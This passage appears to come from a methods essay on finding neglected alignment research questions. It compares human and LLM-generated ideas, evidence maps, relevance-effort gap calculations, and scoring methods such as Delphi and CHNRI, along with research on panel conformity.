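Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) made the most detailed measurement in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*. They took 11,683 published papers in machine learning and natural science and identified four to eight earlier studies that probably led to each one. They gave nine models the titles and abstracts of those earlier studies and had each model propose an idea. Another model sorted all the human and machine ideas by motivation and method, with seven categories for each. Its labels agreed well with those of two of the researchers on a sample of 150 papers.

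Depending on the model, 47% to 64% of the ideas were meant to connect separate lines of work, which is the kind of idea Swanson's method was designed to find. Only 12% of the published ideas had that motivation. Combining or unifying existing approaches was the main method in 23% to 39% of the models' ideas and in 5% of the published ones. People more often replaced one faulty component or separated two things that earlier work had confused.

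Chen, Zhao and Cohan summarise the spread with normalised entropy. If *p*ᵢ is the share of ideas in category *i* and there are *k* categories, it is

−(Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ) / log *k*.

The result is 1 when the ideas are spread evenly over the categories and 0 when they are all in one category. For motivation, the published ideas scored 0.93 and the models' ideas scored between 0.55 and 0.76.

Some of the difference may come from the study's design. The prompt asked models to find gaps across the papers they were given, which encourages them to connect those papers, though the result held up under alternative prompts. The study also compares one model with thousands of authors, and a single researcher's ideas would presumably be narrow too. But an organiser can get more variety by inviting many researchers, and adding models helps much less. Each of the nine models produced at least 47% connecting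 ideas, so any mixture of their ideas would too. The researchers also compared the wording of two models' ideas, and the ideas the two produced from the same papers were more like each other than like the published idea.

More thinking time didn't help. With extended reasoning, the share of connecting ideas rose from 50% to 71% for one small model and from 52% to 59% for a larger one.

Alignment agents show the same tendency. In Chen, Wen and Kirchner's experiment, 98% of the methods for reducing sycophancy trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that built on a well-known 2023 paper. For power seeking, 95% used another standard technique. Wen and colleagues describe an "entropy collapse", in which agents without guidance soon settled on a few approaches.

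### Prompting from varied sources

The usual remedy for models proposing similar ideas is to prompt them differently. Wen and colleagues kept their nine agents from converging by giving each a different starting direction, and those agents also scored higher. Chen, Wen and Kirchner found no improvement in scores when they gave five agents different human ideas, so variety may not always improve results on a fixed test. In a search for neglected questions, though, variety is worth having even if it doesn't raise scores.

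Chen, Wen and Kirchner got more unusual ideas by rejecting any method that a language-model judge rated as insufficiently novel. The winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking. The human experts' ideas scored 36 and 41, so the judge rated the agents' ideas about as novel as the experts' even without this filter. In simulated conversations designed to bring out bad behaviour, the more novel method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy. A filter like this can produce a wider range of ideas, but people still have to decide which of the unusual ones are good.

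Giving a model more of the same literature does not seem to help. When Chen, Zhao and Cohan replaced the abstracts with summaries of the full papers, the two models they tested moved slightly further from the human pattern. Material from outside the research literature may be more useful. *Large language model-assisted research question development in public health* describes how researchers studying an American nutrition programme generated 90 questions with two AI tools. One researcher asked the tools for questions directly, while two others first gave them research articles and a government summary of public comments on the programme.

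An alignment organiser could do the same with incident reports, user complaints or safety investigations from aviation. They could also easily ask for a fixed number of questions from each of Chen, Zhao and Cohan's seven kinds of motivation, which include contradictions, missing explanations and risks of failure. That would stop questions motivated by connecting ideas from filling half the list, though the questions in the other categories might be weaker.

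### Grouping what people submit

Grouping submissions is more routine, and there is better evidence that models can do it. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) assesses a British government tool that has analysed 200,000 responses to public consultations. Several language models draft a list of themes, officials revise it, and the models then assign themes to each response. In blind tests on 11 consultation questions, the tool found about 75% of the themes that human analysts had found. The figure was 90% in live use, but officials started from the tool's list, so they may have missed some of the themes it had missed. The department estimates that the tool saves 50–70% of the cost and time of responding to a medium-sized consultation.

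Models seem to do best when people have already fixed the categories. In one dataset that *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) re-examined, two recent models agreed with the original human coders about as well as the coders agreed with one another (0.44 against 0.45, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Coming up with the categories is harder. *LLMs for Survey Text Analysis* (2026) had GPT-5 and human coders group 903 survey answers. On a similar scale, the coders' groupings agreed with each other at 0.68 and with GPT-5's at 0.54.

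Average agreement doesn't show whether a model will find neglected questions, because it can group almost every submission correctly and still miss the one unusual one. The transport tool produces a separate list of rare themes, called "golden insights". But officials check the tool's work by reading a random sample of responses, large enough to make them about 95% confident that no main theme is missing. If they read 150 of 3,000 responses, a point that only one person made has a 5% chance of being in the sample.

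People could instead judge which questions are alike and use software only to combine their judgments. For *Global challenges and microbial biofilms*, organisers split the submitted questions into four batches, had 12 experts sort each batch into themes, and merged the results by computer. They still found a few duplicates at the end. This method takes far more of the experts' time than using a language model. A reasonable compromise is to have a model suggest duplicates and a person approve each merger. The model could also list the submissions least like any others, so that someone reads those first.

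### Searching for what is absent

A model can also look for gaps directly, by building an evidence map and reporting the empty cells. Chen, Wen and Kirchner's system already does part of this. Four "librarian" agents survey earlier work before the others begin, and another agent uses a literature review to sort methods into families. When the researchers removed the survey from a run on sycophancy, the agents closed 21% of the gap to a perfect score instead of 29%. This is only weak evidence that machine-made surveys are good enough to reveal gaps, because it comes from a single run and measures how well the agents solved a known problem.

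An empty cell may mean that the model missed a study or that the combination makes no sense. A problem that nobody has named will not have a cell at all.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner propose a model that might avoid this last limit by predicting new or rare faults in the next generation of AI systems from those systems' training and capabilities and from the faults of earlier generations. Developers could test it on past systems by giving it only what people knew about one generation and comparing its predictions with the faults that appeared in the next. Unlike the ten-year review of the conservation scan, this test would count the faults the model missed as well as those it predicted, though only if somebody eventually noticed them.

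## Checking that a question is open and under-studied

A researcher who says that nobody is working on a question may only mean that they don't know anyone who is. A panel can agree and still be wrong, since its members often read the same journals and forums. Holliman and Saunders (2025) point out in *Mapping the gap* that a consensus exercise can't by itself show how much research already exists or how large a gap is.

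The risk is greater in AI because neighbouring groups read different literatures. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) analysed 6,442 papers on AI safety and AI ethics from twelve conferences. Homophily, a measure of how far links stay within a group, was 83.1%, and collaboration between the two fields depended on a handful of people. A safety researcher could report a gap in good faith that ethics researchers had already filled.

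An organiser has to check both whether a question is open and whether it is under-studied, because a question can remain open after hundreds of papers or be settled by two good ones.

### The James Lind Alliance rule

James Lind Alliance partnerships have a written test for openness, which Crowe and colleagues describe. A question about a treatment counts as open if either:

- no relevant and reliable systematic review from the last three years addresses it, or
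- such a review exists and shows that uncertainty remains.

A systematic review gathers all the research on a question by a stated method and assesses it together.

The partnerships also require a review's confidence interval, the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well, to include the possibility of no effect. Someone with clinical knowledge also has to confirm that an outcome reported as statistically significant matters clinically.

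The confidence interval is a crude test. Suppose one review finds that a treatment changes the risk of relapse by between −40% and +50%, and another finds a change between −1% and +1%. Doctors learn almost nothing from the first result, but the second shows that the treatment makes hardly any difference, which is an answer. Both questions would still meet this criterion because both intervals include zero.

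The three-year rule has a different weakness. It checks whether anyone has recently summarised the research, not whether anyone has done it, so a question with thirty trials and no recent review counts as open. That is tolerable in medicine, where systematic reviews are common and a missing one is worth commissioning. Alignment has so few systematic reviews that nearly every question would count as open.

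An alignment organiser would therefore have to look for individual papers and forum posts. Three years is too long a window when a result may not hold for the next generation of models, so one year seems more sensible. The clinical criterion is also worth adapting, by asking whether a result holds for the systems people are worried about. The question that Wen and colleagues' Claude agents worked on would then stay on the list, because the method tried with Anthropic's production systems made no detectable difference.

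### Building an evidence map

Checking dozens of questions one at a time is slow, but an evidence map lets a team check them together. Holliman and Saunders note that nobody has established a standard procedure for this. Their map is a good model because it is small and simple. They compared research on emergency care in South Africa's Western Cape with 26 priorities that a consensus exercise had set in 2021.

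1. **Set the limits.** They included papers on emergency medicine from 2017 to 2021 with at least one author at a university in the province.
2. **Collect the papers.** They asked four universities for lists of publications, then searched a database, which turned up 14 papers that the lists had missed. The total was 246.
3. **Practise on a sample.** The reviewers judged some papers separately and discussed their disagreements, so that they would agree on what counts as addressing a priority.
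4. **Match papers to questions.** Holliman compared each paper's title, abstract and keywords with the priorities, and three other reviewers then did the same independently. They read the full text when in doubt.
5. **Record the details.** For each match they noted the study design, the setting and whether the paper was free to read.
6. **Count.** Five of the 26 priorities had no papers.

A zero on this map shows only that local researchers had not published on the question. A team in Nairobi or London might already have answered it. Delaney and colleagues' zeros have the same limit because they cover only three companies.

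Step 5 matters because a topic can be well studied and still lack some kinds of evidence. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) classified 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences to test whether safety research deals with racial harm. Of the 2,182 safety papers, 94% relied on automated metrics, while only about 1% studied people, 0.8% drew on deployed systems and 0.4% audited a system. A map of alignment research that listed only topics would not show these gaps, so it would be better to give each question separate columns for theory, experiments on small models, experiments on leading models, and evidence from systems in use.

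### Calculating the relevance–effort gap

A map of existing research shows which topics have received little study, but some of those topics deserve little. The relevance–effort gap combines the amount of research on a topic with a judgment of its importance. Jucker, Wintle and colleagues used it in *Ten-year assessment of the 100 priority questions for global biodiversity conservation* to revisit the list that Sutherland's group had published in 2009.

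Jucker and colleagues measured relevance by asking 222 conservationists to each score ten randomly chosen questions from 1 to 10. They gave more weight to people who knew the topic, though this hardly changed the results. They measured effort by searching for review articles published since 2009 and judging from titles and abstracts whether each was really about the question. Only 31% of the 6,934 reviews they assessed were, so a count of raw search results would have greatly overstated the effort. They counted reviews to save work, after finding that the number of reviews in a search correlated very closely (0.97) with the number of ordinary papers.

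The calculation has three steps:

1. Take the logarithm of each effort count. A few questions usually have far more papers than the rest, and without logs they would pull up the average.
2. Scale both measures from 0 to 1, using (*x* − minimum) / (maximum − minimum).
3. Keep the questions that are above the mean on relevance and below the mean on effort.

If any question has no papers, the organiser can add one to every count before taking logarithms, since zero has no logarithm. The scaling makes the numbers easier to read but doesn't affect which questions pass.

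Here are five alignment questions with invented scores and counts:

| Question | Relevance | Papers | Log of papers | Scaled relevance | Scaled effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. How can developers detect jailbreaks? | 6.0 | 400 | 2.60 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| B. Can interpretability tools reveal deception? | 8.0 | 120 | 2.08 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| C. How do faults spread between agents that share a memory? | 8.5 | 6 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
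| D. Who can shut down an agent whose operator has gone out of business? | 5.0 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| E. How can testers tell whether a model recognises a test? | 7.5 | 40 | 1.60 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Mean | | | | 0.57 | 0.51 |

B, C and E have above-mean relevance, and C and D have below-mean effort. Only C meets both criteria, so C is the gap.

Suppose the person searching for C used the phrase "multi-agent safety", and a colleague mentions that security researchers call the same thing "prompt infection". Adding that phrase raises the count for C from 6 papers to 150. C's scaled effort becomes 0.81, which raises the mean for all five questions to 0.63, so C is no longer a gap. E's count has not changed, but its scaled effort of 0.57 is now below the mean, so E becomes a gap.

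The result also depends on the use of logs and the choice of cut-off. Without logs, the 400 papers on jailbreaks would have raised the mean to about 114, and E would have passed from the start. Jucker and colleagues describe their cut-off as the average in the text but as the median in a graph caption. In this example, both give C with the original search terms, but with the new terms the mean gives E and the median gives nothing.

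With so few questions, one count can shift the mean a lot. A list of 100 would be steadier, but an organiser should still run the calculation with several sets of search terms and trust only the questions that pass every time. Jucker and colleagues tested how much their effort scores depended on the keywords, the period searched and the reviewers' judgment. Most of their searches required a word such as "species" or "conservation", so they would have missed useful papers that never mentioned a connection to conservation.

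The method can also reject a neglected question because of its low relevance score. In the conservation survey, people tended to give higher scores to questions they knew more about. D may have scored 5.0 because it is unimportant, or because few raters had thought about it. Asking raters how familiar they are with each question, as Jucker and colleagues did, at least shows which low scores to doubt.

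### Measures of effort in alignment research

The most useful public source for checking an alignment question is probably the annual "shallow review" by Arb Research. The latest edition, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, sorts about 800 links from the year to November 2025 into research agendas and estimates the number of full-time staff for many of those agendas. Arb Research gathered the papers of about 120 safety researchers, all Alignment Forum posts, and any paper with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in its title or abstract. A language model helped filter more than 3,000 links, and people then checked the results. The review leaves out misuse, policy and security.

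It is shallow by design, with about two hours of work on each entry, and its staffing estimates are often ranges such as 10–50. If the value of adding one researcher is inversely proportional to the number already working on a topic, that value is five times higher at the bottom of the range than at the top. Adding up the estimates can also count people more than once, because the same person can appear in several entries. For example, the entries for "pragmatic" and "other" interpretability name the same ten people and give the same estimate of 30–60 staff.

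Arb Research also acknowledges that its review mostly captures "legible work on legible problems", meaning things that someone can already write a paper about. The review is therefore most useful for checking whether a known topic is crowded.

Silva's count covers a longer period. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020, or 0.5% of the papers the conferences accepted, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%. Interpretability, red-teaming (attacking models to find their weaknesses) and alignment training made up 72% of the six-year total. Silva used language models to classify the papers from their titles and abstracts. A second model put 85% of a sample of papers into the same broad group as the original classification. That is good enough for large categories, but it gives less reason to trust a category of two or three papers.

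A topic's share of papers can mislead when the total grows this fast. Agent foundations fell from 17.6% of 34 safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% of 1,282 in 2025, which is a change from six papers to about eight. Silva describes the subject as having almost disappeared, but the amount of work hardly changed. Whether agent foundations became more neglected depends on whether its questions became more important in the meantime.

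Delaney and colleagues' study of company papers is now mainly of historical interest, but comparing it with the newer counts shows how much such counts depend on where people look.

| Topic | Papers from three companies, January 2022 to July 2024 | Main-track papers at ten conferences, 2020–2025 | Papers and posts in the shallow review, November 2024 to November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0 | 2 | 22 |
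| Multi-agent safety | 0 | 19 | 24, across two entries |
| Model organisms | 1 | 3 | No separate entry |

Low paper counts at the main conferences are weak evidence that research on catastrophic risks is neglected. Silva concludes that this research is almost absent from the field's peer-reviewed output. That is true of the main conference tracks, where control, scheming, dangerous-capability tests and biological risks together had 28 papers. But Silva left out workshop papers and the tracks for datasets and benchmarks, and much of this work appears as preprints, forum posts and company reports.

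Different definitions can produce different counts from the same papers. Silva compared 4,317 papers that Roytburg and Miller had also classified. The classifications mostly matched for ethics papers, but of the 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had labelled as safety, Silva gave only 27.3% that label. Roytburg and Miller included robustness and the verification of ordinary systems, while Silva required a connection to highly capable AI. Either definition is reasonable, but an organiser has to choose one before counting.

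Strauss and colleagues divided credit for joint papers according to each institution's share of the authors, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI. This cut their sample by about two fifths. The adjustment makes sense for comparing institutions, but counting each paper once is a simpler way to measure effort on a question.

### How counts of effort go wrong

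Strauss and colleagues report that companies increasingly keep findings internal, and the shallow review uses only public information. Databases can also miss published work. OpenAlex, a large open index of research, contained no Anthropic papers, so Strauss and colleagues collected them from the company's website. An organiser can't count secret projects but can ask about them, since someone who isn't allowed to describe a project may still be able to say anonymously that it exists. A question being studied in secret could still be worth studying in public, because outsiders can't use or check an answer they can't see.

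Researchers also study the same problem under different names. Arb Research found that some academics write about "steerability" where others would say "alignment". A more serious case is research on whether making a model safer makes it work less well for some groups. Silva found papers showing that filters for toxic language and alignment training can harm speakers of African American English, but they were all framed and published as ethics research, so a search of the safety literature would suggest that nobody had studied the question. Searches also often return irrelevant papers because "alignment" has other meanings, such as matching up images. Arb Research had to remove papers about indexing sequences. Asking one person from each neighbouring field what they call the problem would probably prevent more errors than a longer list of keywords.

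Some topics have few papers but many people working on them. The shallow review lists 18 outputs in its two entries on iterative alignment, which means adjusting a model in training until it behaves better, and 44 for sparse coding, the family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders. But Arb Research estimates that more than 500 people work on iterative alignment in some sense, mostly in companies' training teams, and only 50–100 on sparse coding. Small groups can have the opposite pattern. Four people working on how AI might learn as humans do produced six outputs, while the 30–60 people in pragmatic interpretability produced three. An organiser who can get staff estimates should use them alongside paper counts, and look into any question that ranks high on one measure and low on the other.

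Sparse coding also shows that a question can attract many papers without much progress. The critiques listed in the review include findings that the method can "interpret" networks with random, untrained weights, and that two runs on the same data find different features. Another reports poor results on practical tasks and a decision to give the method lower priority. Supporters can point to successes on the same list, so the dispute isn't over. It's reasonable to call the question of which concepts a network represents open, but wrong to call it under-studied. A narrower question, such as how to tell a real feature from an artefact, may be both useful and neglected.

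Using language models to build the map adds new errors. A commenter from AE Studio reported that the review's entry on AE Studio's work linked to three real papers but gave them invented titles, and also cited a critique that did not exist. These mistakes got through even though Arb Research had limited its models to simple tasks and watched the results closely. The entry, *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach*, now has the correct titles. An invented paper is especially harmful in a search for gaps because it can make an empty cell look full. Opening every link in the cells with only one or two papers is a quick way to guard against this.

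Finally, counts go out of date quickly. Of the 2,182 safety papers in Silva's six-year sample, 59% appeared in 2025, so a count that stopped at the end of 2024 would have missed more than half of them. Silva's count, made in November 2026, leaves out 2026 because several conferences had not yet published their papers. Organisers should print the cut-off date next to every count. In the week before they publish the list, they should repeat the searches for the highest-ranked questions and ask a few people in the area what work they have started since the cut-off.

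## Scoring questions and the pull toward consensus

Measuring a relevance–effort gap requires relevance scores, which organisers usually get by asking a panel. *Ethics and health research priority setting* (Millum, Sandman and Pinxten, 2024) cites a review of 165 health priority-setting exercises published between 2001 and 2014. About a quarter used the CHNRI method, about a quarter used the Delphi method, and 8% were James Lind Alliance partnerships, whose workshops resemble the nominal group technique. These methods differ greatly in how much raters learn about each other's opinions before settling on a score.

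### How panels produce a score

Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer of the RAND Corporation published the Delphi method in 1963. Experts give anonymous ratings in rounds, and the organisers send each expert a summary between rounds. According to *An introduction to Delphi studies and consensus methods for genetic counselors*, the summary typically gives the average and a measure of spread, and often includes the expert's own previous rating. Some organisers also pass on all written comments, while others pass on only those from experts who gave unusually high or low ratings.

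Many Delphi studies finish with a consensus rule. In *Mixed-methods study to develop extensions to the SPIRIT and CONSORT statements*, on guidelines for reporting clinical trials, participants rated items from 1 to 9 over three rounds. An item reached consensus for inclusion if at least 70% of participants gave it 7 or more and fewer than 15% gave it 3 or less. An item that half the panel rated 9 and half rated 2 would be labelled "no consensus", but so would an item that everybody rated 5, so an organiser who reads only the final categories can't tell the two cases apart.

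The amount of consensus also depends on the questionnaire. *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus* describes a comparison of scales with three, five and nine points. The five-point scale with a 75% cut-off produced the least consensus and the nine-point scale the most.

The nominal group technique, which André Delbecq and Andrew Van de Ven introduced in 1971, is for people who can meet. They write down ideas in silence, then take turns reading them out. They discuss the ideas to clarify them, then vote privately, and the facilitator adds up the votes. *Health research priority setting in selected high income countries* (Bryant, Sanson-Fisher and colleagues, 2014) lists equal participation among the technique's strengths, but notes that the structure can leave too little discussion for people to develop ideas.

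In a common scoring method, each person gives five points to their favourite question, four to the next, and so on down to one. If two people in a group of nine put a question first and nobody else lists it, it gets 10 points. A question that six people put fourth gets 12 and beats it, although nobody ranked it in their top three.

In the CHNRI method, raters never meet or see each other's answers. They consider whether each question meets each of several criteria, and answer yes (1 point), no (0) or undecided (0.5). They can also say that they don't know enough to answer, and the organisers leave those responses out. The score on one criterion is the total number of points divided by the number of answers. If *s*ᵢ is the score on criterion *i* and *w*ᵢ is the weight of that criterion, then

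priority score = (Σ *w*ᵢ *s*ᵢ) / Σ *w*ᵢ.

In *Setting health systems research priorities for Afghanistan* (El Baz, Keats and colleagues, 2025), 55 researchers scored 53 questions on five equally weighted criteria. The highest-scoring question was about what prevents people in Afghanistan from getting immunised.

| Criterion | Score |
|---|---|
| Feasibility | 0.92 |
| Effectiveness | 0.90 |
| Equity | 0.89 |
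| Answerability | 0.91 |
| Reduction in disease | 0.86 |
| Average | 0.896 |

El Baz and colleagues give the overall score as 89.95%, presumably because they averaged the figures before rounding. If 50 people answered on feasibility, with 44 yeses, four undecided and two noes, the entry would be (44 + 0.5 × 4)/50 = 0.92.

CHNRI exercises usually also report average expert agreement, which is the share of raters who gave the most common answer, averaged over the criteria. For the immunisation question it was 0.89.

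Small differences in CHNRI scores mean little. All 53 questions in the Afghan exercise scored between 70% and 90%, so the average gap between consecutively ranked questions was about 0.4 percentage points. If one of the 55 raters had changed every answer on a question from yes to no, that question's score would have dropped by 1.8 points, enough to move it down several places.

The choice of criteria can matter more than the arithmetic. *Setting health research priorities using the CHNRI method* (Rudan, 2016) gives five standard criteria: answerability, effectiveness, deliverability, the potential to reduce disease, and the effect on equity. Novelty appears only in a longer list of options. In the Afghan exercise, feasibility and answerability were both measures of whether researchers could carry out the study, so practicality made up two fifths of the score. Half of the top 20 questions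 were about making better use of existing means.

*Two decades of the CHNRI method (2006–2025)* describes a similar result from five exercises on the main causes of child deaths, which the World Health Organization began in 2009. All five largely favoured research on health policy and health systems. This was reasonable, since children were dying of diseases that doctors already knew how to treat. An alignment organiser who copied the standard criteria would probably also get a list of practical short-term projects, because a question about what makes a system an agent would score badly on answerability. Anyone looking for neglected questions should add a criterion for novelty or for how little work a question has received, or report the practicality scores separately.

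Rudan argues that Delphi gives organisers and opinionated participants too many chances to influence everyone else. But he describes a process with group discussions, so his objection is weaker against a Delphi in which people see only anonymous ratings. He also designed CHNRI, the competing method. In their 2025 paper, Rudan and Sheikh still propose testing the hypothesis that CHNRI produces more reproducible rankings than unstructured expert panels.

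There is better evidence on how many raters a CHNRI exercise needs. In another part of *Setting health research priorities using the CHNRI method*, Yoshida, Rudan and Cousens (2016) repeatedly drew random samples from 91 experts who had scored 205 ideas on newborn health. With 15 raters, a sample's top 20 typically included 12 of the full group's top 20, compared with about two expected by chance. With 55 raters it included 15, and larger samples added little.

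This shows that a large panel gives nearly the same answer twice, but not that the answer is right. The answer also depends on who is on the panel. When Yoshida and colleagues split the 91 panel members into researchers and everyone else, the two groups' top 20 lists had only 10 ideas in common, though some of that difference would have arisen by chance.

### What averaging does to a split vote

Suppose ten raters score three questions from 1 to 5, where each extra point means ten times as much value. A score of 1 means 10 units of value, a score of 2 means 100, and so on.

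| Question | Scores | Mean score | Mean value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ten 4s | 4.0 | 10,000 |
| B | Five 5s and five 2s | 3.5 | 50,050 |
| C | Five 4s and five 1s | 2.5 | 5,005 |

A has the higher mean score. But if each rater is equally likely to be right, B's expected value is (100,000 + 100)/2 = 50,050, about five times A's. The mean score does not reflect this because averaging points on such a scale is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the values, which gives B only about 3,200.

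B comes out ahead whenever each point multiplies the value by more than about 1.62, so the result doesn't depend on tenfold steps. If each point doubles the value, for example, A is worth 16 units and B is worth 18. If each point instead adds the same amount of value, A is better. Most scoring forms don't define a point either way, so organisers should choose a definition and tell the raters.

The CHNRI scale has a stricter limit. A question can score 0.9 on a criterion only if at least 80% of those who answer say yes, because the other 20% add at most 0.1, even if they are all undecided. A question that splits the panel therefore can't rank first if other questions score highly. Raters also can't show that they think a question is exceptional, since yes is the highest answer.

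Disagreement is not in itself a sign of quality. B and C have the same spread of scores, but C is worth half as much as A. B does well because five people gave it the top score, and those five may have misread the question or may have a stake in it. In a list of several hundred questions, a few will also get several 5s by luck.

The people who gave B a 2 may also know something, such as a paper that answered it last year. But even an organiser who thinks there is a 90% chance that the low raters are right should take B seriously, because its expected value would be 0.1 × 100,000 + 0.9 × 100 = 10,090, about the same as A's. This estimate depends on the tenfold steps between scores, but whatever their size, asking both groups for their reasons takes much less effort than researching the wrong question for a year.

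### Conformity and group estimates

Delphi adds a further difficulty, because raters may change their scores to match the group's. Tolon (2005), in *Investigating expert bias toward statistical group feedback in the Delphi Technique*, tested this by giving panellists misleading information about the group's responses. Most tended to move towards the false response. The effect grew over the rounds, and panellists generally became more confident in their answers. Tolon concluded that subject expertise alone does not make someone a good Delphi panellist.

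Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) ran a more detailed experiment on social influence, described in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*. They asked 144 students in Zurich, in groups of 12, to estimate six quantities, such as the number of murders in Switzerland in 2006. Each student estimated each quantity five times and received money for accurate estimates. Between estimates, the students saw the group's average, everyone's individual estimates, or nothing, depending on the question.

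When students saw other people's estimates, their own estimates moved closer together. The students became more confident, but the group's collective estimate (a geometric mean) did not become significantly more accurate. When they didn't see anyone else's estimates, they hardly changed their own.

A formula that Lorenz and colleagues use explains how people can converge without the group learning anything:

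squared error of the group's average = average squared error of its members − variance of their estimates.

Suppose two people guess 8 and 16 when the truth is 10. Their average is 12, so the group's squared error is 4. Their individual squared errors are 4 and 36, averaging 20, and the variance of their guesses is 16. They then see each other's guesses and move to 11 and 13. Their average individual squared error falls to 5, but the variance falls to 1, so the group's squared error is still 4. An outsider who looks at the new guesses will conclude that the answer lies between 11 and 13, whereas the original range included the truth.

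In *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*, Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2014) reached a more favourable conclusion. They had American undergraduates answer 16 factual questions, discuss each one for 90 seconds in an online chat in groups of eight to ten, and answer again privately. The second answers were significantly more accurate on 12 of the 16 questions. Students who worked alone did not significantly improve on any. Gürçay and colleagues suggest that Lorenz's students may not have improved because they saw only numbers, whereas people in a chat can give reasons.

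However, these improvements were in individuals' errors, which can shrink while the group's average stays the same, as in the example of 8 and 16. Discussion also narrowed the range of answers on at least 13 of the 16 questions. The experiment is good evidence that discussion helps the people who take part, but the figures for individuals don't show how much it helps an organiser who will average their answers anyway.

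The two experiments also leave out ordinary meetings, which many fields use. Gürçay and colleagues cite a 1999 review by Gene Rowe and George Wright, which found that Delphi groups generally did better than groups that simply talked. So an organiser choosing between a Delphi and a meeting should usually prefer the Delphi, though independent scores may be better for finding unusual questions.

More recent work suggests that neither independence nor discussion is always best. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants. When a few first estimates were far too high, as often happens with guesses about large numbers, groups tended to do better if some members had more influence than others. One or two such guesses can make a plain average much too high. When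 the first estimates were more evenly spread around the middle, equal influence worked better.

It's hard to say what this implies for ranking research questions. Some questions are probably worth vastly more than others, but a scale from 1 to 5 prevents anyone from giving those an extremely high score. These experiments also all used questions with known answers, and nobody can look up which alignment question matters most.

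A sensible compromise is to use each round for a different purpose. The first round, before anyone has seen the group's opinion, is the best record of what people independently believe, and organisers should keep and publish it. Later rounds are useful for sharing facts, such as whether someone has already answered a question. Raters who lower their scores after reading about an existing study have learned something, but those who do so after seeing only an average may just be conforming.

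Organisers should also show the average score for each group of participants separately. *The COMET Handbook*, a guide for people choosing which outcomes clinical trials should measure, warns that feedback pooled across all participants hides differences between groups.

### How reviewers treat novel proposals

Independent scoring doesn't remove every bias against unfamiliar ideas. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment in a real grant competition at an American medical school. The team recruited 142 researchers to evaluate 150 short proposals on hormone-related diseases, and randomly assigned 15 to each researcher. Applicants and evaluators did not know each other's identities, and evaluators worked alone, so nobody could defer to a famous applicant or a forceful colleague.

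Boudreau and colleagues measured a proposal's novelty as the share of its keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the medical literature, using the standard keywords that describe medical papers. The most novel proposals scored about 2.7 points lower than the least novel on a ten-point scale, after adjusting for the applicant's publication record, the topic, and features of the proposal such as its length.

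Among conventional proposals, slightly more novel ones scored higher. The penalty for novelty fell mainly on the most novel fifth of proposals, which suggests that reviewers like a new idea until it departs too far from what they know.

This is weaker evidence than the random assignment might suggest, because Boudreau and colleagues could randomise who read a proposal but not how novel it was. Their analysis of novelty also used only the 689 evaluations for which they had full information about the proposal, and they can't rule out that the most novel proposals really were worse on average. Even if they were, a bold proposal with a poor average outcome might still deserve funding if it has a small chance of an extraordinary one, and a single score doesn't show that chance.

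Scores for highly novel proposals were no more spread out than scores for the others. Evaluators mostly gave the novel proposals somewhat lower marks, rather than splitting into admirers and sceptics as the raters of question B did. An organiser who searches a list for divided opinions will therefore find questions like B, but may miss ideas that everybody marked down because they were strange.

Evaluators in the experiment also gave lower scores to proposals close to their own research, by up to about one point. Boudreau and colleagues think this is because experts see more of a proposal's faults. Conservationists rating research questions instead favoured familiar ones, perhaps because a one-sentence question has fewer faults to find than a proposal. Either tendency could distort a ranking if the panel has many specialists in some topics and none in others.

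### Publishing the spread and the minority's reasons

The easiest remedy is to publish all the scores for each question as well as the average. CHNRI exercises already provide some of this information by reporting how much scorers agree. *Neonatal survival in complex humanitarian emergencies* quotes an explanation that this measure informs investors and policymakers about "the amount of controversy that surrounds each research question".

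Average expert agreement is a poor measure of controversy. Agreement is 50% when half the raters say yes and half say no, but it is also 50% when half say yes and the rest are undecided, even though nobody opposes the question. A small bar chart of the scores, or just the share of raters who gave the highest and lowest scores, would be more informative. It would also let a funder who is willing to take risks choose different questions from one who isn't.

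Publishing the spread of scores can't help much with ideas that every reviewer scores low. For those, an organiser could measure novelty separately from quality, as Boudreau and colleagues did. A language model or a keyword search could flag questions that combine topics no previous paper has combined, and a person could then reread the ones with low scores. Many would make no sense, but discarding those would not take long.

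A minority report goes further by letting people who disagree with the ranking explain why. This should be most useful when a few raters know something that the others don't. Some Delphi studies already do this between rounds by circulating comments from the highest and lowest raters, though the final list often omits the comments.

Experiments on group decisions provide some indirect support. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (2006), Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues asked groups of three to choose between job candidates, with the relevant facts divided among the members. Groups whose members began with different preferences found the best candidate more often than groups that began in agreement, even when nobody had originally favoured that candidate. This is probably because people who disagree exchange more information. Organisers should therefore circulate a draft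 of any minority report before the last round of scoring, because most of this benefit would be lost if nobody read the report until the list was final.

Organisers could also pay attention to who changes their mind. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* proposes using the people who keep their estimates after seeing other people's, because they may know more. In a Delphi, an organiser could interview the raters who kept an unusually high score through every round. Some will be stubborn rather than well informed, and an interview is a good way to find out which.

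### Reserved places and golden tickets

Publishing disagreement doesn't change the ranking. Organisers who want unusual questions on the list can reserve places for them. In a list of 20, for example, 16 places could go to the questions with the best average scores and 4 to the remaining questions with the largest share of top scores. The organisers should set this rule before they see any scores, so that they can't choose one that favours the questions they like.

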